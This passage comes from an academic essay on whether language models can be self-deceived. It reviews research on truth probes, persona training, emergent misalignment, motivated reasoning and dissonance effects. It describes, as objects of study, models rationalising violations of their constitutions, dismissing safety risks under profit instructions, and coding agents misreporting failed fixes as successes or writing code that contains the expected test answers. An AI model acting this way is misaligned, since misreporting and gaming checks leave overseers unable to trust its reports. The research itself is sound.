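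The researchers think the plain prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, so that its false statement was sincere. That would be an honest mistake rather than self-deception, because the evidence in the conversation supported the falsehood and no motive was needed to explain why Gemini accepted it.

A model that says p in one context and not-p in another may have lied, played a part or changed its mind. To tell these apart, a researcher should keep the evidence the same and vary how they ask the question. Varying the incentives is riskier, because a belief that depends on a motive might disappear along with the motive.

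The same paper points out that it is hard to compare words with deeds in a model that only converses, since nearly all its actions are statements. An agent with tools can act against its own assertions, which makes the coding agent a better subject than a chatbot. Checking its actions against its assertions is close to Lynch's test of what people will risk on the assumption that p is true.

### Fifteen historical personas

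Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a model that talks like a historical figure also takes on that figure's false beliefs. Their 15 personas included ten real people, among them Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They ran the main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the central ones on a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B.

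For each persona, they had another model write 120 "era-believed" falsehoods, which the person would probably have accepted. One of Darwin's was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They also collected 120 falsehoods that the person would have rejected, on similar topics. A method that merely made a model more receptive to falsehoods would affect both groups equally.

They gave the models these personas in four ways:

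- a prompt describing the person's identity, era, style and knowledge;
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the person;
- persona fine-tuning, which trained the model on 300 answers in character;
- character training, which trained the model towards a written description of the person's voice and worldview, and then on the character's reflections about itself.

The comparison case was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. After training on bad medical advice, Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended test questions, compared with none before.

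A truth probe measured how far each method moved falsehoods towards "true", on a scale where a model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true statement scores 1. There were also two behavioural tests. In one, the researchers wrote a false claim into the conversation as if the model had made it, and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they followed the claim with a question whose answer depended on it. Another model judged the replies. These are the results for Llama:

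| Training | Movement towards "true" | Falsehoods defended | Falsehoods used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28, for historical-evil falsehoods | 56%, for falsehoods of all kinds | 82%, for falsehoods of all kinds |

The order on the probe was the same for Qwen, at 0.04, 0.089 and 0.15.

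Persona fine-tuning changed what Llama said far more than what it seemed to believe. Llama answered questions about its identity in character 98.4% of the time, so it had adopted the persona. Yet when challenged, it usually gave up the falsehoods that people of the character's era believed, often while still speaking as the character. It wasn't simply conceding every point, because 64.9% of the time it defended truths that the persona would have accepted. Prompts and biographical examples also changed the model's internal representation of truth very little.

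Emergent misalignment is harder to interpret, because the figures in its row cover different statements. The 0.28 is for two categories of "historical evil", denying atrocities and praising the people who committed them. The behavioural figures are for 390 falsehoods in 13 categories, including plain errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The misaligned model defended falsehoods at high rates in every category, although the probe's output hardly changed for the plain errors. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the behavioural tests detected a general tendency to stick to whatever the model had apparently just said.

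The evidence that the misaligned model believes its falsehoods is therefore strongest for the historical-evil falsehoods, where the probe results and the behaviour changed together. For the plain errors, only the behaviour changed. The model defended even true statements just 35% of the time, so it may still believe a claim that it abandons after one sceptical remark.

Character training moved falsehoods less on the probe, but its effect on behaviour was more selective. Llama defended 62% of the falsehoods believed in the persona's era but only 13.5% of the matched falsehoods that the persona would have rejected. It also became much more likely to deny modern truths. This pattern fits a person with an outdated picture of the world better than general stubbornness. But the persona's prompt was still in place during the tests, so a very thorough performance could also explain the results.

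The ranking on the probe is also approximate. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the 0.124 in one place as movement towards "true" and in another as a gap between the two kinds of falsehood. They also measured it at an earlier layer than the 0.28. At the later layer the gap was 0.201, still smaller than 0.28.

The amount of training does not seem to explain the difference between playing a persona and emergent misalignment. The researchers trained one copy of Llama on 7,049 examples of Ada Lovelace's voice and another on the same number of examples of bad medical advice. The falsehoods moved 0.17 in the Lovelace copy and 0.44 in the medical-advice copy. The Lovelace copy defended 3.3% of its falsehoods, and the medical-advice copy defended 45.8%.

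A model can therefore state a falsehood fluently and in character while showing little sign of believing it. Other kinds of training bring falsehoods closer to belief, because the model also represents them more like true statements, maintains them when challenged and uses them in its reasoning. The size of this shift depends partly on what the probe measures.

### What truth probes may track instead

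Researchers train truth probes on statements whose truth is settled, but the true statements differ from the false ones in other ways too. Herrmann and Levinstein list properties that a probe might pick up by mistake, such as being accepted by scientists, being believed by most Westerners, or being true and easy to check online. In earlier work, they found that one probing method was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

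If the probe in the persona study tracks scientific acceptance, a low score for the claim about the aether shows only that the model represents the claim as one scientists reject. The model might still believe it, since a person can firmly believe in the aether while knowing that scientists don't.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is. They ruled out the possibility that the probes were detecting what the persona would say by training a separate probe to detect that, which relied on an almost unrelated direction in the activations. But *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that surrounding text with no bearing on a statement's truth could substantially change where this kind of probe placed the statement.

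A probe can also make a believed falsehood look disbelieved. Slocum and colleagues trained stricter probes that could distinguish most planted falsehoods from genuine facts. One of these probes responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. The probe may have been detecting traces of that style, which would not show whether the model disbelieved the claims.

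*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the usual probes measure how far a statement lies from a boundary between "true" and "false", so even a good probe's score is not a degree of belief. After persona fine-tuning, falsehoods believed in the persona's era averaged 0.43 for Llama on Sturgeon and colleagues' scale. That number is only a position between two averages, so its closeness to Mele's threshold of 0.5 does not show that the model nearly believed them. The model might also have no view. *The Trilemma of Truth* recommends a "neither" category for this reason, and *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also separates suspended belief from belief and disbelief.

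The probes may also read information that the models don't use. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) leaves this question open, but experiments by Mendozza and Søgaard suggest that at least some models do use it. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), probes seemed to follow the model's own judgment when that judgment was wrong, and they helped predict when the model would take back a mistaken answer. A test for self-deception needs a probe of this kind, because a probe that detected only truth would never reveal a false belief.

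### Falsehoods reached by reasoning

None of the models in the persona study arrived at its falsehoods by weighing evidence. Prompts or training gave the models their outlook, and in the behavioural tests the researchers also supplied the claims. The study therefore bears on Mele's first condition but not on the others. A falsehood instilled by training is more like a belief from upbringing than like Don's judgement of his referees.

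A researcher could combine these methods to study a belief that a model reached by reasoning. Once the coding agent had concluded that its fix worked, the researcher would copy the whole conversation many times and continue each copy differently, as Smolin and Wilder did. One copy would be asked to state a probability, another to choose between bets, a third to respond to a challenge, and a fourth to decide whether to build the next part of the program on the fix. If a single number near 0.67 predicted all these responses, that would be good evidence that the agent believed its fix worked. If the agent reported success but bet against the fix and avoided relying on it, it would seem more likely to be lying.

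## Whether the bias in a model's reasoning is motivated

If the coding agent bets on its fix, builds on it and defends it, it plausibly believes the fix works. Mele's second condition also requires that a motive biased how the agent treated the failing test. People and machines can both make errors that lean in one direction without any motive, so the agent's error could be large and convenient and still come from a cold, or unmotivated, bias.

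### Motives and cold biases in a model

Mele asked how Don would treat the same evidence if he had no stake in the answer, and we can ask the same about a model. If a coding agent's bias toward dismissing failing tests is cold, it should remain whatever the agent prefers. If the bias comes from a preference for success, the agent should take a failing test seriously when success no longer matters, and should even believe it too readily when failure would suit it better.

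The direction of a model's errors can't show on its own whether the bias is motivated. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* discusses an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gave models explicit rules and asked whether one party could contact another through a chain of links. The models' errors differed between complete chains and chains with a missing link, and Wu and colleagues took this asymmetry as a sign of a hidden preference or deceptive intention. But the models may have represented one kind of chain less well, or lacked the ability to do the task. Even a real leaning towards one answer would not show that the model had anything to gain from it. A proofreader who overlooks missing words will pass too many faulty sentences, but not because he wants them to be correct.

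A model can also reproduce a human bias because the prompt names the experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, reran psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B followed the group 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment, but never when the prompt described a routine group task. It sometimes stated the correct answer and then overrode it, so it had apparently not misjudged the lines. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either prompt.

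The name of the experiment may have worked as an instruction to behave like one of Asch's subjects. If so, the model was neither biased about the lines nor under social pressure. Bose found a different pattern for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number that someone has just mentioned. The number had no effect on the model's estimates of real quantities, but it almost completely determined its estimates of invented ones. The model had no other information about the invented quantities, so using the number may have been reasonable.

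### Whether a trained-in preference can play the role of a desire

Many philosophers think a state is a desire because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Someone who wants a repair to succeed does more than announce success. She chooses methods she expects to work, tries another when one fails, and weighs the repair against other things she wants.

In slides on reinforcement learning (training by reward), de Font Reaulx defines basic value as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. New information can change what a person wants. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. A preference that responds to information in this way resembles a desire more than a fixed tendency to produce certain words does.

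The coding agent might have a preference of this kind. Suppose rewarding successful repairs has made it write careful code, switch tools when the first one doesn't help, and abandon a quick fix when it learns that the fix would break another part of the program. These behaviours depend on both the agent's preference and what it takes to be true, so the preference would qualify as one of Thormann's g-desires. If the same preference also makes the agent discount a failing test, it biases the agent's reasoning much as Don's hope biased his.

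Such a preference might show in a model's choices. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares what five models report about their motivation with the tasks they choose, the effort they make and how well they perform. A self-reported preference that also predicted a model's choices and effort would be a better candidate for a motive than one that appeared only in its self-reports.

The case against motivated bias begins with Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that people often misdescribe reward as the thing a trained agent is after. Turner argues that reward changes the agent's network, and the agent need not value it. Rewarding an agent for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever processes recognise rubbish, seek it out and put it away, which Turner compares to chiselling grooves. Reward might similarly leave the coding agent with a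 habit of writing reassuring remarks after a test fails, because such remarks came before reward in training, without the agent wanting anything.

However, Turner concludes only that agents will probably not value reward itself above all else. An agent that looks for rubbish and puts it away may still want the place to be tidy. Such a desire would be enough for Mele, since Sam's desire is about Sally and not about whatever pleasures and pains shaped it.

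It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour which motives training has produced. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), compares several predictions about the motives of highly capable systems. Such systems might pursue reward for its own sake, acquire a mixture of habits that depend on context, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each of these would produce behaviour that earns a lot of reward, so success in training doesn't show which one is present.

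*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* names three possibilities. "Fitness-seekers" aim at reward or something close to it. "Schemers" earn reward in order to gain power for some other goal. "Kludges" pursue a collection of substitutes for what training selects, such as flattering the user or writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem.

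These possibilities have different consequences for self-deception. A fitness-seeking coding agent would want its report to earn reward, and a false report of success might do that whether or not the agent believed it. The agent would then have a motive to lie, and probably a reason to keep track of the truth in private. A preference for repairs that really succeed is more like Don's hope, because it concerns whether p is true. A kludge might include a tendency to conclude that repairs succeed, which could distort belief directly, but a critic could call that tendency a habit rather than a motive.

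*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* adds an objection about whether a model's objectives are its own. A model's training and prompt together determine what it does, apart from random variation in word choice. Any objective that explains its behaviour might therefore have come from outside, and the paper argues that no experiment on deceptive behaviour has yet identified an objective of the model's own.

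But Mele's second condition concerns what a motive does, regardless of where it came from. People also get desires from their genes, parents and advertising, and those desires can bias their thinking. The objection is stronger when the objective exists only in the prompt. A model that favours profit because of one sentence in its instructions, and stops when someone deletes that sentence, may just be following an instruction.

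Even an objective stated in the prompt may not drive the model's behaviour. In the same paper's simulation of a trader with an illegal tip, some prompts included an instruction to maximise quarterly returns. When hiding the tip preserved the trader's gains, this instruction raised the preference of Google's Gemma model for hiding it by 12 percentage points. When hiding the tip forfeited the gains, the instruction should have lowered that preference, but it still raised it by 3 points. Alibaba's Qwen model showed the same pattern, with increases of 9 and 4 points. The comparison was exploratory, and separate checks suggested that the models had not registered the payoffs reliably. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model told to seek profit chooses an action because it is profitable.

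### Excuses for behaviour that training rewarded

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied preferences that they had trained into a model themselves. They rewarded Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, for behaviour that later instructions would forbid. There were five settings:

- In one, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests.
- In two, the model had to recommend either a safe option or a gamble. The researchers rewarded one copy for choosing the safe option and another for choosing the gamble.
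- In the last two, the choice was between a smaller payoff now and a larger one later, and again they rewarded the two copies for opposite choices.

The model produced 16 responses to each request, and training used the best and worst as examples of what to do and what to avoid. The researchers then gave each trained copy a "constitution", a list of principles that required the opposite of what they had rewarded, and tested the copy on problems it had not seen.

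Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the constitution less and less, and their reasoning increasingly excused the violations. One model reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so lead to change. Another was instructed to choose the greatest long-term benefit but chose the immediate payoff, and suggested that it might not even need the larger one in a year.

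To measure this trend, Howe and Carroll had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also scored 50 examples. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46, though in one case they were at opposite ends of the scale. That is fairly good agreement for this kind of judgement, but all 50 examples came from one setting, and the human rater was not independent of the study. The excuses also increasingly persuaded a small model that was monitoring for violations.

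The best evidence of a motive comes from training copies of the same model with opposite rewards. The copies faced the same kinds of problem, but one came to make excuses for gambling and another for being cautious. A cold (unmotivated) bias that the model had before training couldn't explain both. The preference each copy learned in training therefore explains which way its reasoning leaned, but that preference could be a habit of recommending one kind of option rather than a desire for what the option offers.

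Howe and Carroll define motivated reasoning as reasoning by someone who has a desired outcome in mind. In their phrase, a model that reasons this way "thinks what it wants to think", and it might sincerely believe its own distorted reasoning. They did not separately test whether their models wanted anything or believed this reasoning. Researchers sometimes use the term even more loosely. *Catching rationalization in the act* applies it to models that adopt an answer hinted at in the prompt, though a hint need not give a model any reason to want that answer.

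The result is limited because the models misread their instructions, not evidence about a fact. Whether to take a smaller payoff now is partly a matter of taste, so recommending it does not amount to a false belief. The nearest candidate for p is the claim "this recommendation follows my principles", which was often false even though the model had the text of the principles as evidence. If the model believed the claim, its case would be closer to Don's, because he also misread a text in front of him. But the researchers would need tests of belief to distinguish such a model from one merely defending its answer.

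Another limit is that, outside the setting with harmful requests, the main prompt asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it worked through the principles. This order invites a model to defend an answer it has already given. Howe and Carroll reply that the model writes the whole response in one go and has the principles available from the start. They also tried a stricter prompt that told the model to follow the constitution. With this prompt, the models complied more on average, but in most settings compliance still fell and motivated reasoning still grew during training, though less smoothly. The order of the main prompt therefore probably strengthened the effect without creating it. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, on a single small model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

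### Saying p more readily without believing it

A preference can also change what a model reports without changing its beliefs. Training can penalize an agent's false reports unequally, just as the costs of error are unequal in Mele's account. Suppose the coding agent loses 4 points for reporting failure when the fix works, and 1 point for reporting success when the fix is broken. The ratio is the same as for Josh the chocolate lover, so reporting success has the lower expected penalty whenever P, the probability that the fix works, is above 0.2.

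The agent began with odds of 4 to 1 that its fix worked. Suppose this time it runs a less reliable test, and the test fails, which counts 12 to 1 against the fix. The odds fall to 4 to 12, and P falls to 0.25. The expected loss is now 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for reporting success and 0.25 × 4 = 1 for reporting failure. The agent should report success, even though it correctly thinks the fix is probably broken.

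This agent has a motive and makes a misleading report, but it has no false belief. An agent that discounted the test to 2 to 1 would make the same report with a P of 0.67. An even bet on the fix would distinguish them:

| Agent | Weight given to the failed test | Probability that the fix works | Report | Takes an even bet on the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair reasoning, equal costs | 12 to 1 | 0.25 | Failure | No |
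| Fair reasoning, costs of 4 and 1 | 12 to 1 | 0.25 | Success | No |
| Discounts the test, equal costs | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | Success | Yes |

Only the last agent could be self-deceived. The middle agent has a lower threshold for saying p.

The seriousness of each possible error could still affect belief indirectly, by changing how the agent investigates. An agent for which abandoning a working fix is the most serious error might rerun every test that fails and accept every test that passes the first time. Rerunning only the failures need not mislead the agent if it counts all the results. But if it lets a later pass replace an earlier failure, it will become too confident in its fixes. The unequal seriousness of the errors would then have biased how it treated the evidence, as the second condition requires.

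*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tried to separate a change of threshold from a change of judgement. Eight models acted as an assistant at a fictional manufacturer. Each read a document with an ambiguous warning sign and a reassuring comment from a company expert. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but a safety coordinator noted that this was still below the number that required a report to the board.

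Some prompts also told the assistant that its main objective was to maximise profitability, and warned it against both raising needless alarms and missing real risks. With these instructions, the models dismissed the risk 6.8 percentage points more often and recommended telling the board in 60.5% of cases, compared with 74.4% without them. The effect varied greatly between models. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed the risk about 21 points more often, while the rate for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did not change.

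The models also rated the same risks as less severe when they had the profit objective. According to So, the objective must have changed their judgement, because a change in the threshold for raising an alarm would not have affected the severity ratings. But the models had to rate severity as "high", "medium" or "low", and each of those ratings has a threshold too. A model that has become reluctant to alarm the board might also become reluctant to write "high". A further problem, which So acknowledges, is that the form didn't specify whether "severity" meant danger to people or harm to the business. More than 99% of the chains of thought acknowledged the risk. This fits a model that sees a danger and plays it down at least as well as it fits a model that has stopped believing in the danger.

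So also varied the models' objective. Telling models only to maximise profit raised the rate at which they dismissed risks by 8.3 points, and telling them to maximise growth or efficiency had a slightly larger effect. An equally forceful instruction to prioritise safety changed the rate by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. From this, So concludes that the direction of the objective matters. But if these objectives work as motives, one might expect a safety objective to make the models more cautious than no objective would. Perhaps they were already giving safety as much weight as they could.

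In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when the model reasoned for longer, which suggests that longer reasoning can override a shortcut. A reasoner with a strong motive might have used the extra time to find better excuses. The result therefore points slightly towards a cold (unmotivated) bias, though it rests on only ten trials for each combination of conditions.

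### Trying to give a model a motive

Psychologists can often give people a motive by telling them something about the task. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested whether the same methods work on models. They repeated four American studies of political opinion on ten models, without assigning the models a personality. The original studies had 8,558 human participants in total.

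In one of the original studies, people read about an energy law. Some expected to justify their party affiliation afterwards, and their opinions moved towards their party's position. Others expected to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to encourage accuracy, and their opinions did not move. The other studies varied factors such as how divided the parties were over an issue, or whether a scientific finding had become political.

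If the models responded as people do, the versions of each study that raised human support for a policy should also have raised the models' support. Pate and colleagues measured this with a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when they are opposite. GPT-4o mini reached 0.53 on the energy study but −0.26 on another, and no model had a strong positive correlation on any study. Only three of the ten models answered often enough for a fair comparison in all four studies. Asking some models for their reasons, or giving them demographic profiles in one study, did not produce the human pattern either.

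This is good evidence against assuming that a model will react to a political prompt as a voter would, but it is weak evidence about trained-in preferences, because the experiment may never have given the models a motive. People with a party affiliation feel pressure when they expect to have to justify it, but a model may have no affiliation to justify. A fair experiment would threaten something that the model's training had rewarded, as a failing test does for the coding agent.

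Assigning a persona is a more direct way to supply a motive. In a 2025 paper by Dash and colleagues, *Persona-assigned large language models exhibit human-like motivated reasoning*, assigned traits such as political affiliation and gender affected how models did on their tasks. Pate and colleagues contrast their own results with these and suggest that any motivation a model shows may depend heavily on its persona.

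If the bias is motivated, it is unclear whose motive it is. On Shanahan's role-play view, the motive may belong only to the character. The coding agent's preference would be a different case if it persisted through changes of persona.

### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

According to the theory of cognitive dissonance in psychology, people dislike inconsistency between what they think and what they do, and sometimes change their opinions to remove it, especially when they believe they acted freely. If models did the same, they would have something like a motive that nobody had put in the prompt.

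Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for this effect in GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about a statistical topic, and then rated Putin on four questions. Before the questions, the researchers told it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions", but its ratings still moved in the direction of the essay.

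The researchers reported the size of each shift as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. In their first study, with 50 essays of each kind, *d* was 2.16 for favourable essays and 1.80 for hostile ones, compared with the control essays. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large, but comparing these results with human ones is risky because fifty runs of one model may vary much less than fifty people do. A smaller spread makes *d* larger even if the opinions move by the same amount.

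The second study used 900 runs and varied whether the model appeared to have a choice. Some prompts told it which essay to write. Others said it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful. The shift was larger with the apparent choice than without it, at 2.75 compared with 2.01 after favourable essays and 1.83 compared with 1.37 after hostile ones.

The simplest explanation of the basic shift is that a model predicts each piece of text from the text before it, so an essay that praises Putin makes further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may be part of the explanation, particularly because the model's ratings of Putin moved even when it had no choice, which is unusual in people. But they argue that this doesn't explain why the shift was larger when the model appeared to choose. To check whether apparent choice had led to better essays, which might have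 been more persuasive, they adjusted for another model's ratings of the essays. The effect of choice was about as large as before.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reply that a prompt affects a model only through the context window, and that this includes the effect of offering a choice. Offering a choice changes the prompt's wording, and small changes of wording can alter a model's output in ways that people find surprising. They also ran three new versions of the first study in which the user sometimes supplied the essay, and the ratings still shifted toward the essay's position. A motive for consistency wouldn't explain a shift toward an essay the model didn't write, so the basic shift needs no motive.

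Cummins and colleagues did not rerun the comparison between choice and no choice, so their experiments do not explain that result. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they attributed sentience to GPT-4o. They say they claimed only that it mimics human dissonance. They also say that new data undermine their critics' evidence.

The effect of choice could also come from GPT-4o's training text, which probably includes accounts of human dissonance experiments and their results. The offer of a free choice followed the standard wording of those experiments. Bose's method of comparing a familiar scenario with an invented one could help test this, though the five experiments Bose completed did not include dissonance. Mele's conditions also require a false belief, and the ratings were mostly opinions about a politician, which are not clearly false.

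### A comparison that would isolate a motive

Howe and Carroll trained models to have opposite preferences but did not test how the models weighed evidence about a factual claim p. So's study kept the evidence the same but put the objective in the prompt. A better experiment would train opposite preferences into copies of one model and then give every copy the same evidence about p.

One copy of the coding agent would earn reward when its repairs worked, a second for finding real faults in repairs, and a third for giving accurate probabilities. All three would see the same mix of working and broken fixes, and of reliable and unreliable tests. Otherwise the first copy might learn that most fixes work, and its confidence would reflect experience rather than a motive. For the first two copies, the reward should depend on hidden checks of the program or the fault, and never on the agent's verdict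 about whether a fix works, because rewarding the verdict could produce only a habit of announcing success or failure.

Before running a test, each copy would say how much a failure should count against the fix. Suppose they all say 20 to 1. The test then fails, and the researchers ask for a probability, offer bets and see whether the copy builds on the fix. They repeat this with fixes that another agent wrote, and give both agents the same track record so that authorship is not itself evidence. For the copy that earned reward for repairs, the possible explanations predict different results:

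| Explanation | Its own fix fails a test | Another agent's fix fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cold bias about tests | Discounts the failure, and bets accordingly | Discounts it just as much |
| Lower threshold for reporting success | Reports success, but bets against the fix | Bets against the fix |
| Motivated bias | Discounts the failure, and bets on the fix | Gives the failure its full weight |

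The copy rewarded for finding faults provides a further check. A motivated bias should make it too sceptical of passing tests, while a cold bias already present in the original model should affect all the copies in the same way. It would be especially revealing if the weight a copy gave a test result differed from the weight it had stated before the test. This would resemble Don's two readings of the referees' comments, except that the impartial reading would come first. The researchers would need many runs of each copy, just as Kunda needed many students.

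Someone who thinks reward only creates habits could still say that training had taught the first copy to dismiss failures of its own code. The researchers could answer this objection by preventing the agent from questioning the test. The agent might then choose an easier test, stop looking for bugs sooner, or consult the reviewer most likely to approve. Training would not have rewarded these methods separately, so a single habit would not explain them. If the agent dropped all of them as soon as it learned that the repair no longer mattered, the best explanation would be a single preference for success that guided its choice of methods, much as Sam's desire guided his questions, reasoning and investigation.

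## Whether conflicting representations amount to contradictory beliefs

Suppose a preference for success has biased the coding agent into believing that its fix works. This is enough for self-deception on Mele's account. But a probe might still detect, in the agent's activations, a representation that the fix is broken, and a defender of the dual-belief requirement would then say that the agent believes this too. If the agent does hold both beliefs, it seems to be in a state of mind that is impossible according to the static paradox.

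### What the paradox needs besides a conflict

Inconsistent beliefs are common. Someone can believe that a shop is open, that Ruth or Sam is always behind the counter when it is open, that Ruth is in Paris and that Sam is in hospital, and might hold all four beliefs for days before noticing that they can't all be true.

Believing p and believing not-p is a more direct conflict, but it still isn't a logical impossibility. "She believes p" and "she believes not-p" can both be true of one person, because neither statement denies the other. To make her state of mind impossible, we have to add one of two principles:

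1. Combination: anyone who believes p and believes q also believes "p and q". She would then believe "p and not-p", which nobody who understands it can believe.
2. Exclusion: anyone who believes not-p does not believe p. She would then both believe p and not believe it, so our description of her would contradict itself.

Combination does not always hold if believing something means giving it a probability above 0.5. Suppose the coding agent gives each of two unrelated fixes a 2/3 probability of working. The probability it gives to both working is 4/9, which is below 0.5, so it believes that each fix works without believing that both do.

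Exclusion holds for anyone whose degrees of belief in p and not-p add up to 1. But suppose one part of a system assigns p a degree of 0.67, while another part, using different information, assigns not-p a degree of 0.83. Each part can be coherent on its own. The two degrees are inconsistent only if we attribute both to a single believer who has combined them.

The paradox therefore requires one subject who believes p and not-p at one time and in full awareness.

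### One subject, one time, full awareness

It is not obvious what the one subject would be in a language model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several candidates in *Where is the Mind*, including the model itself, which takes part in many conversations at once, and the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in a single conversation. They favour the virtual instance and two views that count minds partly by persona.

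Whether a conflict amounts to contradictory beliefs depends on what counts as the subject. Suppose a model represents p as true in one conversation and not-p as true in another. If the model is the subject, it has contradictory beliefs, but if each instance is a separate subject, two subjects disagree, as two people might. If personas count as subjects, even a single conversation could contain more than one.

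Some philosophers doubt that any subject lasts through a conversation. A model runs once for each token (a word or part of a word). Jonathan Birch argues that successive runs are too weakly connected psychologically to belong to one persisting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each run uses stored results from earlier runs as well as the text. For example, when Meta's Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it has 64,000 separate channels to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

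These channels also affect what "at one time" means. A representation formed while the model was reading the test result can still influence a sentence it writes much later, so the question is whether representations of p and not-p both influence the model's choice of the same piece of text.

Full awareness is harder to establish, because nobody knows whether models are conscious. The closest functional substitute is a single reasoning process that can use both representations and compare them.

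### Different answers to different prompts

Mele discusses a woman who has set her watch a few minutes fast. When asked the time, she reads out "11:10". When asked whether the watch is accurate, she says that it is a little earlier than that. Her answers conflict, but she may not have been thinking about the adjustment when she gave the first one, or she may just act as if the watch were right.

Models also give conflicting answers. In an example from Smolin and Wilder, a model gives a 60% probability for an event but refuses a two-to-one bet on it, as though the probability were below 1/3.

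One degree of belief can explain both responses if the model applies a different threshold to bets. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the researchers presented a decision as a bet. This effect, which risk aversion could explain, largely disappeared in the strongest models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also found that larger models more often pass consistency checks on their stated beliefs.

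In a further test relevant to hidden second beliefs, Smolin and Wilder used two numbers instead of one to explain a model's responses to each case. If one belief governed what a model said and a contrary belief governed what it chose, two numbers should have predicted the responses better, but adding the second made no detectable difference. These cases gave the models no stake in the answer, however, so the result doesn't rule out a second belief in a model with a motive.

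### Conflict between layers

Within a single run, a model can favour one answer in its middle layers and another in its last layers. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared plain questions with versions in which the user stated a wrong opinion. The models processed the two versions almost identically through the early and middle layers, but diverged sharply in the last layers, where the user's opinion overrode what the model had learned.

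Conflicting representations need not involve two beliefs. Someone adding up a bill may get to forty pounds and then remember a discount, without believing both totals. A model's middle layer might likewise contain an unfinished calculation. However, the model repeats this process for every token, so the correct answer could reappear and be overridden each time. That would be more like repeatedly having a thought and dismissing it than like changing one's mind.

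A representation may also be easiest to detect at one layer but affect the output most at another. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied three forms of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The forms were easiest to tell apart at layer 18, but removing the relevant information there had little effect on the output. For two of the forms, the same intervention was about 80 times as disruptive at layers 22 and 26.

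### A probe that disagrees with the output

The most striking mismatches are between a probe's reading and the model's answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family 1,200 logic problems. Each had premises and a possible conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion followed. It did in half of the problems, and in the rest a single change of meaning had made the conclusion invalid.

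The model answered "YES" every time, yet a probe trained on other logical structures could tell the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. Given one of each, the probe scored the valid one higher 96% of the time.

Before a model answers, it gives a score to each possible next token. Villuri and colleagues looked at the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO", and this difference alone ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 89% of the time. The model leaned further towards "YES" for valid conclusions, but it leaned so far towards "YES" in general that it gave the invalid ones the same answer. This doesn't establish that the model knew which conclusions were invalid and said otherwise.

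In an example with invented numbers, "YES" scores about 6 points higher than "NO" for valid conclusions and about 4 points higher for invalid ones. A model that answers "YES" whenever the difference is above 0 will always answer "YES", but with a cut-off of 5, most of its answers will be right. A similar correction raised the real model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing it four worked examples had almost the same effect.

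So most of this mismatch came from a badly placed threshold. The model resembles the agent that estimates the odds correctly but reports success too readily, except that nothing here suggests a motive. Its "YES" wasn't good evidence of belief either, because the model still mostly answered "YES" when the researchers reversed the question. If each "YES" expressed a belief, the model would have believed that many conclusions followed and also believed that they didn't.

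Villuri and colleagues compare the probe with the output scores to distinguish three situations:

- If the output scores separate true from false but the answers don't, the threshold is wrong.
- If a probe separates them but the output scores don't, the model has a verdict that its answers conceal.
- If neither separates them, there is no sign that the model has a verdict at all.

Concealment comes closest to a hidden belief, but there was little of it in the logic problems. The probe beat the output scores by 0.076 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and by 0.008 in a larger model. Another task involved an ant moving around a grid. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, the probe reached 0.70 and the output scores 0.59. On long paths, both were close to guessing.

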